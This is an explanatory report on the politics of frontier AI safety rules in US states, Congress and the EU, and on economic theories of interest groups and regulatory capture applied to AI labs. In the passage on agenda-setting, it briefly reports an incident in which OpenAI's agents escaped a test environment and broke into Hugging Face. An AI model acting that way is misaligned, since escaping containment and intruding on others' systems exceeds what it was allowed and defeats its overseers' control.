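# Who writes AI safety rules, and whose interests the rules serve

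## Which AI safety rules exist and who can shape them

AI safety rules are laws, regulations and agreements that aim to stop artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The most contested ones concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that develop it. These frontier labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A typical rule requires a lab to publish a plan for preventing a catastrophe, test its models for dangerous abilities and report accidents. Legislators and officials in US states, in Washington and in Brussels write the rules, while companies, investors, unions and campaigners press them for changes.

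The labs do not all push for the same rules. During the 2026 US election campaign, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour stricter AI rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave money to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend without limit if it does not coordinate with candidates). Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who had sponsored New York's frontier AI law. Saying that "the industry" supported or fought a rule therefore explains little without specifying which companies did so, at what stage, and what they stood to gain.

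### Rules in force and rules pending

Three US states have enacted frontier AI laws, though only California's is in force as of December 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed that law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and applies from 1 January 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law's whistleblower protections and requirements for disclosures to the state take effect in January 2027, and its requirements for safety plans and audits follow in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine,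 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The three laws share a core, described in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. They apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations, a rough measure of scale. The heaviest duties fall on developers with large revenues, which in Illinois means more than $500 million a year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Those developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, defined as risks of at least 50 to 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage. The details differ. A lab normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California but 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Fines stop at $1 million per violation in California and can reach $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states.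 Only Illinois requires a yearly audit of the company's safety practices by an outside body.

Lawyers interpret this record differently. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine treats the three laws as a de facto national standard because labs offer the same models in those states as everywhere else, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork of state laws. This disagreement matters because the burden of complying with many different state laws is a leading argument for replacing them with a single federal law.

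The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a Code of Practice explains how developers of the riskiest models can meet them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state law. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties apply to particular uses of AI and are separate from the Act's rules for frontier models.

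In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge laws that are "more than minimally burdensome" and the Commerce Department to list them (The News International, *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning*, 2026). It also outlined limits on federal funding for states with onerous laws. An executive order cannot override a state law, as a court or Congress can, so this one works mainly through the threat of lawsuits and lost funding. The threat has had mixed results at best. Six months after the order, states were regulating more, though with narrower bills than those governors had earlier vetoed or derailed (Levy, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). The administration's further proposal against state laws in July 2026 singled out a Colorado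 law on "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

The White House has preferred agreements with AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026), but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* noted that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no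 deadline for finishing (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The administration also runs a scheme for testing models before release. The scheme is voluntary on paper, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* disputes that it is voluntary in practice.

Congress has passed no frontier AI law, and the debate centers on two drafts. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would write much of the content of state laws into federal law, add audits every six months, and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Senate negotiators were working on a different text in September. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would impose a duty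 of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. At the end of that month, Duball described Congress as at an impasse, with Trump still against legislation. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats are set to control both chambers from January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to start again.

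### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Both drafts would use preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law on the same matter. How much state law they would displace depends on whether Congress sets a floor, which lets states demand more than the federal rule, or a ceiling, which forbids them to. If Congress required labs only to publish safety plans, Illinois could keep its yearly audit under a floor but not under a ceiling.

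A federal ceiling on state AI laws sometimes means weak rules, but not always. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike out in July 2025 came with no comparable federal safety duties. The Obernolte–Trahan draft is harder to classify. It would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, probably including all three frontier laws, but it would also require audits twice as often as Illinois does, by federally licensed auditors. States would keep their general laws and their laws on how companies offer and use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that these can be cleanly separated from laws on development, because a state law on chatbots may in practice require a company to train its model differently.

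In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI development immediately and to preserve the states' power to oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026).

### Four stages of influence

A group can influence a rule when officials decide what counts as the problem, when someone drafts the text, when legislators amend or block it, and when an authority enforces it.

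The reach of a safety rule depends on which risks it names. CSIS found that every US frontier bill it compared covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control, and that most also cover loss of control over AI. The EU adds large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, so a lab whose model manipulates its users may face trouble under EU rules but not under SB 53. Some interests have regular access to officials who discuss such questions. The American Bazaar reported that the president's council of science advisers includes the heads of Meta, Nvidia and the chip maker AMD, Oracle's executive chairman and the investor Marc Andreessen. Their membership is evidence of access, but it doesn't show how much influence they have. Events can also change the agenda in ways no lobbyist wanted. In April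 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and an administration hostile to regulation began to consider reviewing models before release. The order it issued in June made the review voluntary. The attorneys general built their letter around an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models.

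Groups that can give legislators workable text have an advantage when bills are being drafted. Anthropic published a model transparency framework while the states were debating their bills, and explicitly recommended it to lawmakers. CSIS observes that the bills which became law resemble what companies were already doing, while more demanding bills failed. This could mean that labs wrote the rules to suit themselves, or that legislators chose duties they knew somebody could carry out. Illinois modelled its law on those of California and New York, so wording that a group secures in one state may also appear in another state's law.

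Amending or blocking a bill takes less expertise and offers more chances for influence. A bill has to get through committees, two chambers and a governor, and opponents need to stop it only once. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier and much stricter bill, in 2024 after considerable industry pushback. Versions of both SB 53 and RAISE required outside evaluation, but those requirements were removed before the governors signed the bills. Federal preemption is another way to block state rules, since a single act of Congress could override laws that opponents failed to stop in three states.

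The rules also have to be enforced. Only the Illinois attorney general can bring a case under SB 315, so the law's effect will depend on that office's staffing and willingness to sue. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. States can also use laws that aren't specific to frontier AI. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing safety testing. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would leave such general laws in place.

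### The interests at stake

| Interest | What it can win | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | One national rule; public trust; rules that weigh more on competitors | Compliance costs; freedom to release models on their own schedule |
| Investors | Faster growth of the AI companies they own | Returns, if rules delay products or favour rival companies |
| Chip and cloud firms | Steady demand for computing power | Sales, if rules slow training or put duties on suppliers |
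| Professions, such as doctors, lawyers and auditors | Tasks reserved for licensed people; paid work checking AI | Clients and fees, as AI takes over services |
| Labour unions | Warning of layoffs; a say over AI at work | Members' jobs; state protections that preemption would remove |
| Safety advocates | Binding limits on dangerous models | Momentum, if a weak rule appears to settle the matter |
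| Child-safety and conservative groups | Limits on what chatbots do with minors; state power over technology companies | State laws they have already won |
| General public | Lower risk of disaster; useful and cheap products | Safety under weak rules; choice and low prices under rules that shelter incumbents |

Several of these stakes already appear in the bills. SB 1047 would have put duties on companies that supply computing power, while SB 53 and RAISE apply only to model developers. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would require employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI is a substantial factor, and its licensing scheme for auditors would create a market for a new profession.

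Groups in the same row don't always agree, and groups from different rows can take the same position. OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of SB 315, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, in the same year that money from the companies or their president went to opposing sides in elections. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected to the Obernolte–Trahan draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group also objected, but its complaint was that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

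### What would prove capture

When Pritzker signed SB 315, he blamed the lack of a federal law on politicians in Washington, many of whom, he said, "are captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). People on every side of AI policy make this charge, which is hard to prove.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated or otherwise organised group steers rules or their enforcement away from the public interest and towards its own. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, proposed a standard of proof. Anyone alleging capture must define the public interest in terms that others can dispute. They must also show that policy moved away from it and towards the group's interest, and that the group acted to bring about the change in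 a way that could plausibly have caused it. Carpenter and Moss wrote about regulated industries, but the same standard makes sense for a union, a profession or a campaign group.

Neither lobbying nor profiting from a rule is enough to show capture under this standard. A group may lobby for something that serves the public, or lobby and fail. Capture can produce weak rules, but it can also produce rules that are too strict for the group's rivals or aimed at the wrong problem. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the public still gains from the regulation, though less than it should, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new one.

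New York's RAISE Act at first required outside audits of AI labs, but the signed text does not. Such audits serve the public because an outside evaluator may catch what a lab overlooks or would rather not report. The suspicion that labs had the requirement removed is plausible but unproven. CSIS mentions "fierce opposition" to the clause without identifying the opponents, and the governor may have doubted that enough competent evaluators existed. Letters, meeting records or successive drafts could settle the question. Anyone who blames the labs would also have to explain why, seven months later, OpenAI and Anthropic approved of an Illinois law that mandates audits.

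## Why some groups organise and others do not

The suspicion that AI labs killed the audit requirement in New York's RAISE Act draws on the general idea that a few companies with a lot at stake can beat millions of people who each have a little at stake. The economist Mancur Olson explained why this might be so in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A new law usually benefits every member of a group, including those who did nothing to get it passed. Each member does best by leaving the work to others, which economists call free-riding, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody does the work. Because of this collective action problem, people who share an interest may not organise to pursue it, though many political scientists of the time assumed they would.

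### Who would pay for a campaign

In Olson's model, a member of a group gains by paying for an entire campaign for a law alone if the law is worth more to that member than the campaign costs. As more people share a given total gain, each member's share shrinks, and it becomes less likely that the law is worth that much to any one of them.

A rule might be worth $1 billion to each of five labs and cost each of 300 million people $20. It would do more harm than good, because the public would lose $6 billion and the labs would gain only $5 billion. If a campaign for or against the rule cost $50 million, any one of the labs could pay for it alone and still come out $950 million ahead, but no member of the public would spend that much to save $20.

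Seventeen cents from each person would also cover the bill, but one person's 17 cents doesn't noticeably improve the chance of stopping the rule, and someone who gives nothing still saves $20 if the others succeed. A lab with $1 billion at stake gains by spending $10 million if this raises its chance of success by more than one percentage point, while a person with $20 at stake gains by giving $1 only if that dollar raises the chance by more than five points. Even learning about the rule probably takes more than $20 worth of time.

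Small groups have a milder version of the same problem. A lab acting alone would stop spending once another $10 million bought less than one percentage point, although the five together would benefit from spending until $10 million bought only a fifth of a point. If one lab stood to gain $3 billion and the others $500 million each, the lab with the most to gain would end up paying for the campaign while the others relied on it to do so. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

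Large groups do sometimes organise, and Olson attributed this to selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties, separate from the group's cause, that depend on whether a person joins. The American Medical Association helped its members fight malpractice suits and published a journal that 89% of doctors in a Michigan survey received. Its political power was a by-product of these services. University professors had no lobby of comparable strength, which Olson thought was because separate learned societies ran their journals and conferences. Many US states required lawyers to join the bar association.

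Much of Olson's evidence for the advantage of small groups came from directories. Business accounted for 825 of the 1,247 organisations in a federal index of lobbies from the late 1940s. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. But Olson argued that business as a whole has the usual problems of a large group, and that its general associations were no stronger than the main union federation. A company with a political interest of its own is a "group of one" and has nobody to free-ride on. AI labs are a small group when they all want a single national rule, but five separate lobbies when a rule would help one of them at the expense of another.

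Olson thought his theory worked less well for religious and charitable causes, where people may act for the benefit of others. A footnote adds an exception for movements that promise a utopia. If the benefit is nearly infinite, even a tiny share of it, or a tiny improvement in the odds of getting it, could make contributing worthwhile. Campaigners who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone may reason similarly, which would make them easier to recruit than people who stand to lose $20.

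### What industries want from government

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, extended the argument from lobbying to regulation, concluding that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In return, an industry gives the party in power votes and resources such as campaign donations. A politician who turns down requests from ten industries makes ten determined enemies, while the voters who gain hardly notice the refusals. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to Olson, since producers succeed in organising and consumers fail.

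Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, listed four things that industries seek: cash, barriers against new competitors, measures that weaken substitutes or support complementary products, and fixed prices. Barriers are often better for an industry than cash, because new firms would enter to share a subsidy. American oil refiners had obtained import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business, had not let in a new trunk airline since 1938.

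*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) applies Olson and Stigler to AI. Dickinson, a law professor who would rather leave AI to the courts and existing general law, expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. That could happen, but it doesn't follow from the theory alone, because the companies would have to agree on a rule and gain more from it than it cost them. Stigler accepted that some rules plainly hurt the industries they apply to, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey, but considered these exceptional.

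Stigler's tests gave the theory modest support. One looked at state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s. Stigler expected states to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railways competed less with trucks because they mainly carried freight over long distances, and where the roads were good. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Another test asked whether occupations won licensing laws earlier in states where they were larger and more urban. Of 22 estimates for 11 occupations, nine were statistically significant, all in the expected direction. Stigler conceded that the results were "not robust". A retrospective in ProMarket calls the sentence about regulation being "acquired" the article's clearest overclaim. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The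 Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

### Why nobody gets everything

If industries buy regulation, it isn't obvious why politicians ever hold anything back. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, offered an answer in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). Suppose a politician sets the price p in an industry. A higher price annoys consumers, but it also raises the industry's profit π, which brings the politician support. Political support M is greatest where the two effects cancel out:

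M_p + M_π × π′(p) = 0

Here M_p is the change in consumer support from a small price rise, and it is negative. M_π is the support gained from an extra dollar of profit, and π′(p) is the extra profit from a small price rise. Profit peaks at the price a monopolist would choose, so π′(p) is zero there and only the negative term remains. A slight price cut from that point would please consumers and cost the industry almost nothing, so a politician who wants support will set the price below the monopoly level.

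By the same logic, a safety law might give labs one national rule in return for regular audits, roughly as the Obernolte–Trahan draft would. Peltzman's model predicts a bill with something for each side when an industry has influence. But legislators might also write such a bill because they thought both parts were good policy, so its text alone cannot show which happened.

Gary Becker, also at Chicago, argued in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) that groups push back harder as a policy becomes more wasteful. The waste, or deadweight cost, is the value that a policy destroys instead of transferring. In the example of the five labs it is $1 billion, the difference between the public's loss and the labs' gain. More waste discourages groups from lobbying for favours and encourages the taxpayers who pay for those favours to resist. Competition for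 political favours can therefore also produce rules that correct market failures. But this only helps the public if somebody does push back. If the rule cost each person $40 instead of $20, it would be far more wasteful, but hardly anyone would have enough at stake to spend an evening opposing it.

The theory was soon challenged when Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, since both industries had been among Stigler's examples of successful control over entry. Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, returned to the theory's central assumption, that politicians pursue their own interests like everyone else. The theory could still hold if regulation loses its defenders when it stops producing rents, meaning income above what competition would allow. This explanation fits airlines fairly well, because they had competed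 away much of their gain by flying half-empty planes, but it fits trucking badly, because firms and unionised drivers still had a great deal to lose.

Peltzman later took a milder view than Stigler's. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule may improve safety overall and still suppress competition. Large drug companies can more easily afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective, and many small banks closed under the costs of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010. An AI safety law could therefore make AI safer even if it favours large labs.

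### Four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that a single theory could cover all regulation. To test capture theory, he sent students in the late 1970s to study how government agencies worked, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. Their work went into a 1980 book of the same name. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of the book, quotes Wilson's view that a single explanation of regulatory politics is about as helpful as a single explanation of disease.

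Wilson's alternative was to ask whether the costs and benefits of a policy fall on a few people or on many.

| | Many people benefit | A few benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people pay** | Majoritarian politics: Social Security | Client politics: a licensing law that reserves medical advice for doctors |
| **A few pay** | Entrepreneurial politics: a frontier AI safety law | Interest-group politics: a preemption law that overrides the states |

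In client politics, as Stigler described, the winners organise and the losers don't. Medical licensing is the usual example. Doctors keep out competitors, and each patient pays slightly more. Licensing is no longer purely client politics if the competitor is an AI company with its own lobbyists. A licence to train frontier models is harder to classify, because it could protect the public at the labs' expense or protect established labs from newcomers.

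A frontier safety law fits Wilson's category of entrepreneurial politics, because a few labs bear the costs and everyone shares the protection. The name refers to politicians, journalists or campaigners who take up the cause of an unorganised public and gain votes or a reputation by doing so. From Olson's argument alone, one would expect such laws to pass rarely, but three states have enacted one. Either political entrepreneurs overcame the labs' resistance, or the labs resisted little because, as CSIS observed, the successful bills mostly required what labs were already doing.

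Preemption gives the labs a single rule and takes some protection from the residents of each state. It also takes power from state attorneys general and threatens laws that unions and child-safety groups have won. All of these opponents were organised before AI, so preemption does not fit the pattern of client politics. A proposal with organised groups on both sides may well fail, as the moratorium on state AI laws did.

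The grid is hard to use when nobody knows where the costs and benefits will fall. DeLong credits this objection to the legal scholar Peter Schuck, and it applies strongly to AI, where an audit might cost a lab a few million dollars or delay its most valuable product by months. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on interest groups, adds that politics itself decides who bears the costs, so the distribution of costs can't simply be the cause of the politics. The chapter instead sorts policies by whether their supporters and opponents are organised. For example, Congress has repeatedly rejected background checks for buyers at gun shows, although about 80% of Americans support them. The National Rifle Association can reward and punish politicians, while future victims of gun violence, like future victims of an AI accident, cannot organise because they don't yet know who they are.

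Groups other than companies can also benefit from client politics. Wilson reasoned that if airlines try to capture their regulator, professors will try to capture the National Science Foundation and teachers the Department of Education (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2013).

### What a political prize is worth

The losses from rent-seeking include the effort that goes into it. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that lawyers and lobbyists who fight over a privilege could have produced something useful instead. Anne Krueger named rent-seeking in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), and estimated that the rents from import licences in Turkey came to about 15% of the country's national product in 1968. Krueger argued that if firms spent as much to obtain a rent as it was worth, the whole amount would be a loss to society.

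Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980) supplied a model of how much rivals will spend. Imagine n identical firms competing for a prize worth V that only one of them can win, such as an exclusive government contract. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. A firm that spends x while the others together spend Y can expect to make

V × x/(x + Y) − x

It should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

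V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1

Since the firms are identical, they all spend the same amount, and Y equals (n − 1)x. Substituting this gives x = (n − 1)V/n², so the firms together spend (n − 1)V/n. For a prize of $5 billion, two firms would spend $1.25 billion each, or half the prize in total. Five would spend $800 million each, or $4 billion in total. As the number of firms grows, total spending approaches the value of the prize.

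Actual political spending is far below these sums. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder drew attention to the gap in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Defence companies and their employees gave about $13 million to candidates and parties in the 2000 election cycle, when the government was buying some $134 billion a year from defence contractors. The paper concludes that most donors are individuals who give because they enjoy taking part in politics, and that donations buy little influence. It reviews about 40 studies of votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four cases, donations had no significant effect or appeared to have the opposite effect to the one intended.

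Their figures leave out lobbying, on which companies and other groups spend considerably more than on donations to candidates, and super PACs, which did not exist until 2010. Even with this money included, the total is small compared with what the government hands out.

Weak opposition could explain part of the gap, because a powerful group that faces little resistance has no reason to spend much. If two rivals value a prize at V₁ and V₂, in Tullock's model the first spends V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)² and wins with probability V₁/(V₁ + V₂). Suppose the five labs act together for their $5 billion, and free-riding leaves the public's defenders fighting as if only 1% of its $6 billion, or $60 million, were at stake. The labs would then spend about $59 million and the defenders $700,000, and the labs would win 99 times out of 100. Free-riding on both sides can also keep spending down. *When Olson Meets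 Dahl* uses a model to show that free-riding weakens a group's influence but may leave the group better off, because its rivals lobby less fiercely too.

Studies that estimate the return on lobbying also suggest that small sums can matter. Karam Kang, in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), studied energy bills in Congress in 2007 and 2008. Lobbying barely changed the chance that a bill would pass, but the bills were worth so much that the average return was still above 130%. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz, in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009), found a far higher return for companies that lobbied for a 2004 tax break on foreign profits, which saved $220 for every dollar they spent. This is weak evidence about lobbying in general, because it comes from a single successful campaign and Congress might have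 passed some version of the tax break anyway. The amounts that AI labs and investors spend on lobbying are better evidence of how much they care about the outcome than of whether they got the one they wanted.

### Does organised money win?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, found a weak link between resources and success in Washington lobbying. From 1999 to 2002, the researchers followed a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on, and they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, partly because rich and poor groups were often on the same side.

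This is evidence that the better-funded side can't buy a new law whenever it wants one. It is weaker evidence that money doesn't matter, because existing policy already reflects the victories of groups that were powerful earlier, and those groups only have to prevent change. Few older laws cover frontier AI, so groups have little existing policy to defend there. The difficulty of changing federal law helps those who want no safety law, but it also hinders those who want Congress to override the states.

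Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in national policy and checked whether each change happened within four years. They then compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income and affluent Americans (those at the 90th income percentile) and the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries. On a scale where 1 would be a very strong effect, the estimated influence on policy was 0.76 for affluent Americans, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, for middle-income Americans. Business groups had more influence than mass-membership groups.

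Critics have mostly attacked the comparison between average and affluent citizens, whose influence is hard to separate because the two groups usually agree. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The rich got their way on 53% of these and the middle class on 47%. Omar Bashir ran the statistical model on simulated data in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) and found that it could greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens. The model also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Gilens and Page replied that it is "democracy by coincidence" when average citizens win only because the affluent agree with them.

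The dispute does not much affect their estimate for interest groups, but that estimate is a correlation, and groups may back proposals that were going to pass anyway. *Investing in Influence* presents a theoretical model in which persuasive lobbying moves policy away from what the majority wants, but a model can only show that this is possible.

Experiments are rare in this field, but Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran one for *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told some of them, chosen at random, that the people who wanted to attend were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices had been told this. The experiment is strong evidence that donations buy access, but it didn't test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote.

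Over the long run, the groups that Olson expected to stay inactive have become somewhat more active. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* counts 13,776 organised interests with representatives in Washington in 2006, about twice as many as in 1981. The number of public-interest groups more than doubled, but they still made up only 4% of the total, while corporations, trade associations and professional bodies made up 52%.

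### What the theory leaves out

Ideas helped bring about airline deregulation, even though most airlines opposed it. By the mid-1970s, most economists who studied the industry thought that regulation kept fares too high. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings in 1975, and Alfred Kahn, an economist who became chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1977, began to loosen its controls before Congress acted. Wilson also thought that ideas played a large part in regulation. DeLong reports that Wilson believed an agency's choices depend heavily on what its leaders learned in college a decade or two earlier, and that officials are often less interested in expanding their power than in avoiding a scandal.

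A public shock can change a bill's chances faster than lobbying can. In 1962 Congress was considering a weakened bill on drug safety when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly abroad, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Within months Congress passed a stronger law that required companies to prove that new drugs worked. But someone still has to write the law, and Senator Estes Kefauver had proposals ready after years of investigating the drug industry.

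Public attention can make up for a lack of organisation, since politicians may look after unorganised voters if they fear that these voters will punish them later. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* adds that the voters must be able to connect the harm with the politician's decision. This would be easier if the politician had voted to abolish a safety law than if the politician had voted to change the definition of an "incident" on page 40 of a bill. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper similarly found that managers usually got the corporate takeover rules they wanted as long as the public wasn't paying attention.

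A political entrepreneur can supply the attention. Ralph Nader, then an unknown lawyer, published a book on dangerous cars in 1965, and General Motors hired detectives to look into his private life. The company's president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee in 1966, and Congress passed a car safety law later that year. Nader and the politicians who took up the cause did not need millions of drivers to contribute, because they gained reputations that nobody else could free-ride on.

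Rich donors can solve the same problem with money. The political scientist Jack Walker surveyed several hundred national associations for *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983) and found that most citizen groups had started with help from patrons such as foundations and wealthy individuals. In Olson's terms, a patron who cares enough about a cause is the one member who finds it worthwhile to pay for the whole campaign. Donors can therefore fund full-time lobbyists for a widely shared interest, such as protection from AI disasters, even if hardly anyone in the general public contributes. But those lobbyists then depend on their donors' view of what the public needs.

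## How moral advocates and businesses have written rules together in other industries

A campaign that struggles to raise money from the public may still find an ally in a company that would profit from the rule the campaign wants. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle named such alliances after two groups that supported the same American liquor laws. Baptists wanted bars and liquor stores closed on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted their legal competitors closed for the day.

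### What each partner supplies

Yandle arrived at the idea while working for the government's Council on Wage and Price Stability, which he joined in 1976 to review other agencies' proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. More surprisingly, some companies feared that he would get rid of expensive rules. Yandle concluded, as Stigler had, that companies often want regulation because it protects them. Regulators like simple, uniform rules because they leave less room for mistakes and are easier to enforce, even when a subtler rule would achieve the same goal for less money.

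Yandle described the division of labour more fully in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). The Baptists argue in public that a rule serves a good cause, which gives politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. The bootleggers stay in the background and spend some of their expected profits on politics. Yandle thought neither group could get the rule passed alone. After it passes, the Baptists also help the bootleggers by watching for violations.

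Which moral arguments succeed may depend on who is in power. Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, found in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that winning arguments differ a great deal from one administration to the next. A company that wants the same clause after an election may therefore need a new ally.

The partners don't have to make a deal or even meet. A minister and a bootlegger can each press the same legislator for a ban on Sunday liquor sales without knowing about the other. In the early 1990s, court rulings and regulations to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres, but lumber prices soared and the company's first-quarter profit rose by 81%. Yandle counts this as a success for bootleggers and Baptists, although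 the profits alone don't show that Weyerhaeuser had anything to do with the rules.

In a 2014 book, Yandle and the economist Adam C. Smith distinguished four arrangements between businesses and moral advocates. A business may adopt the moral language itself, the two groups may work separately, they may cooperate, or a politician may coordinate them.

The details of a rule tend to favour the business partner because it cares most about them. Baptists might be as happy with a ban on Sunday drinking as with a ban on Sunday sales, but only the ban on sales helps bootleggers. Environmentalists may accept either a limit on emissions or a requirement to install a particular device. A company that owns the patent on the device gains only from the requirement, so it will lobby for that, and often nobody has as much reason to lobby for the limit. Yandle's other warning signs include stricter standards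 for new plants than for old ones and "grandfather" clauses, which exempt whatever already exists.

Nearly every rule helps some business, so anyone who knows the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory can find examples almost everywhere, as Yandle admitted. This makes the theory easy to apply and hard to refute. The theory also leaves out voters, who don't appear in Yandle's 1983 article, according to Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*. A convincing case has to meet a standard of proof like Carpenter and Moss's.

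### Scrubbers for clean coal

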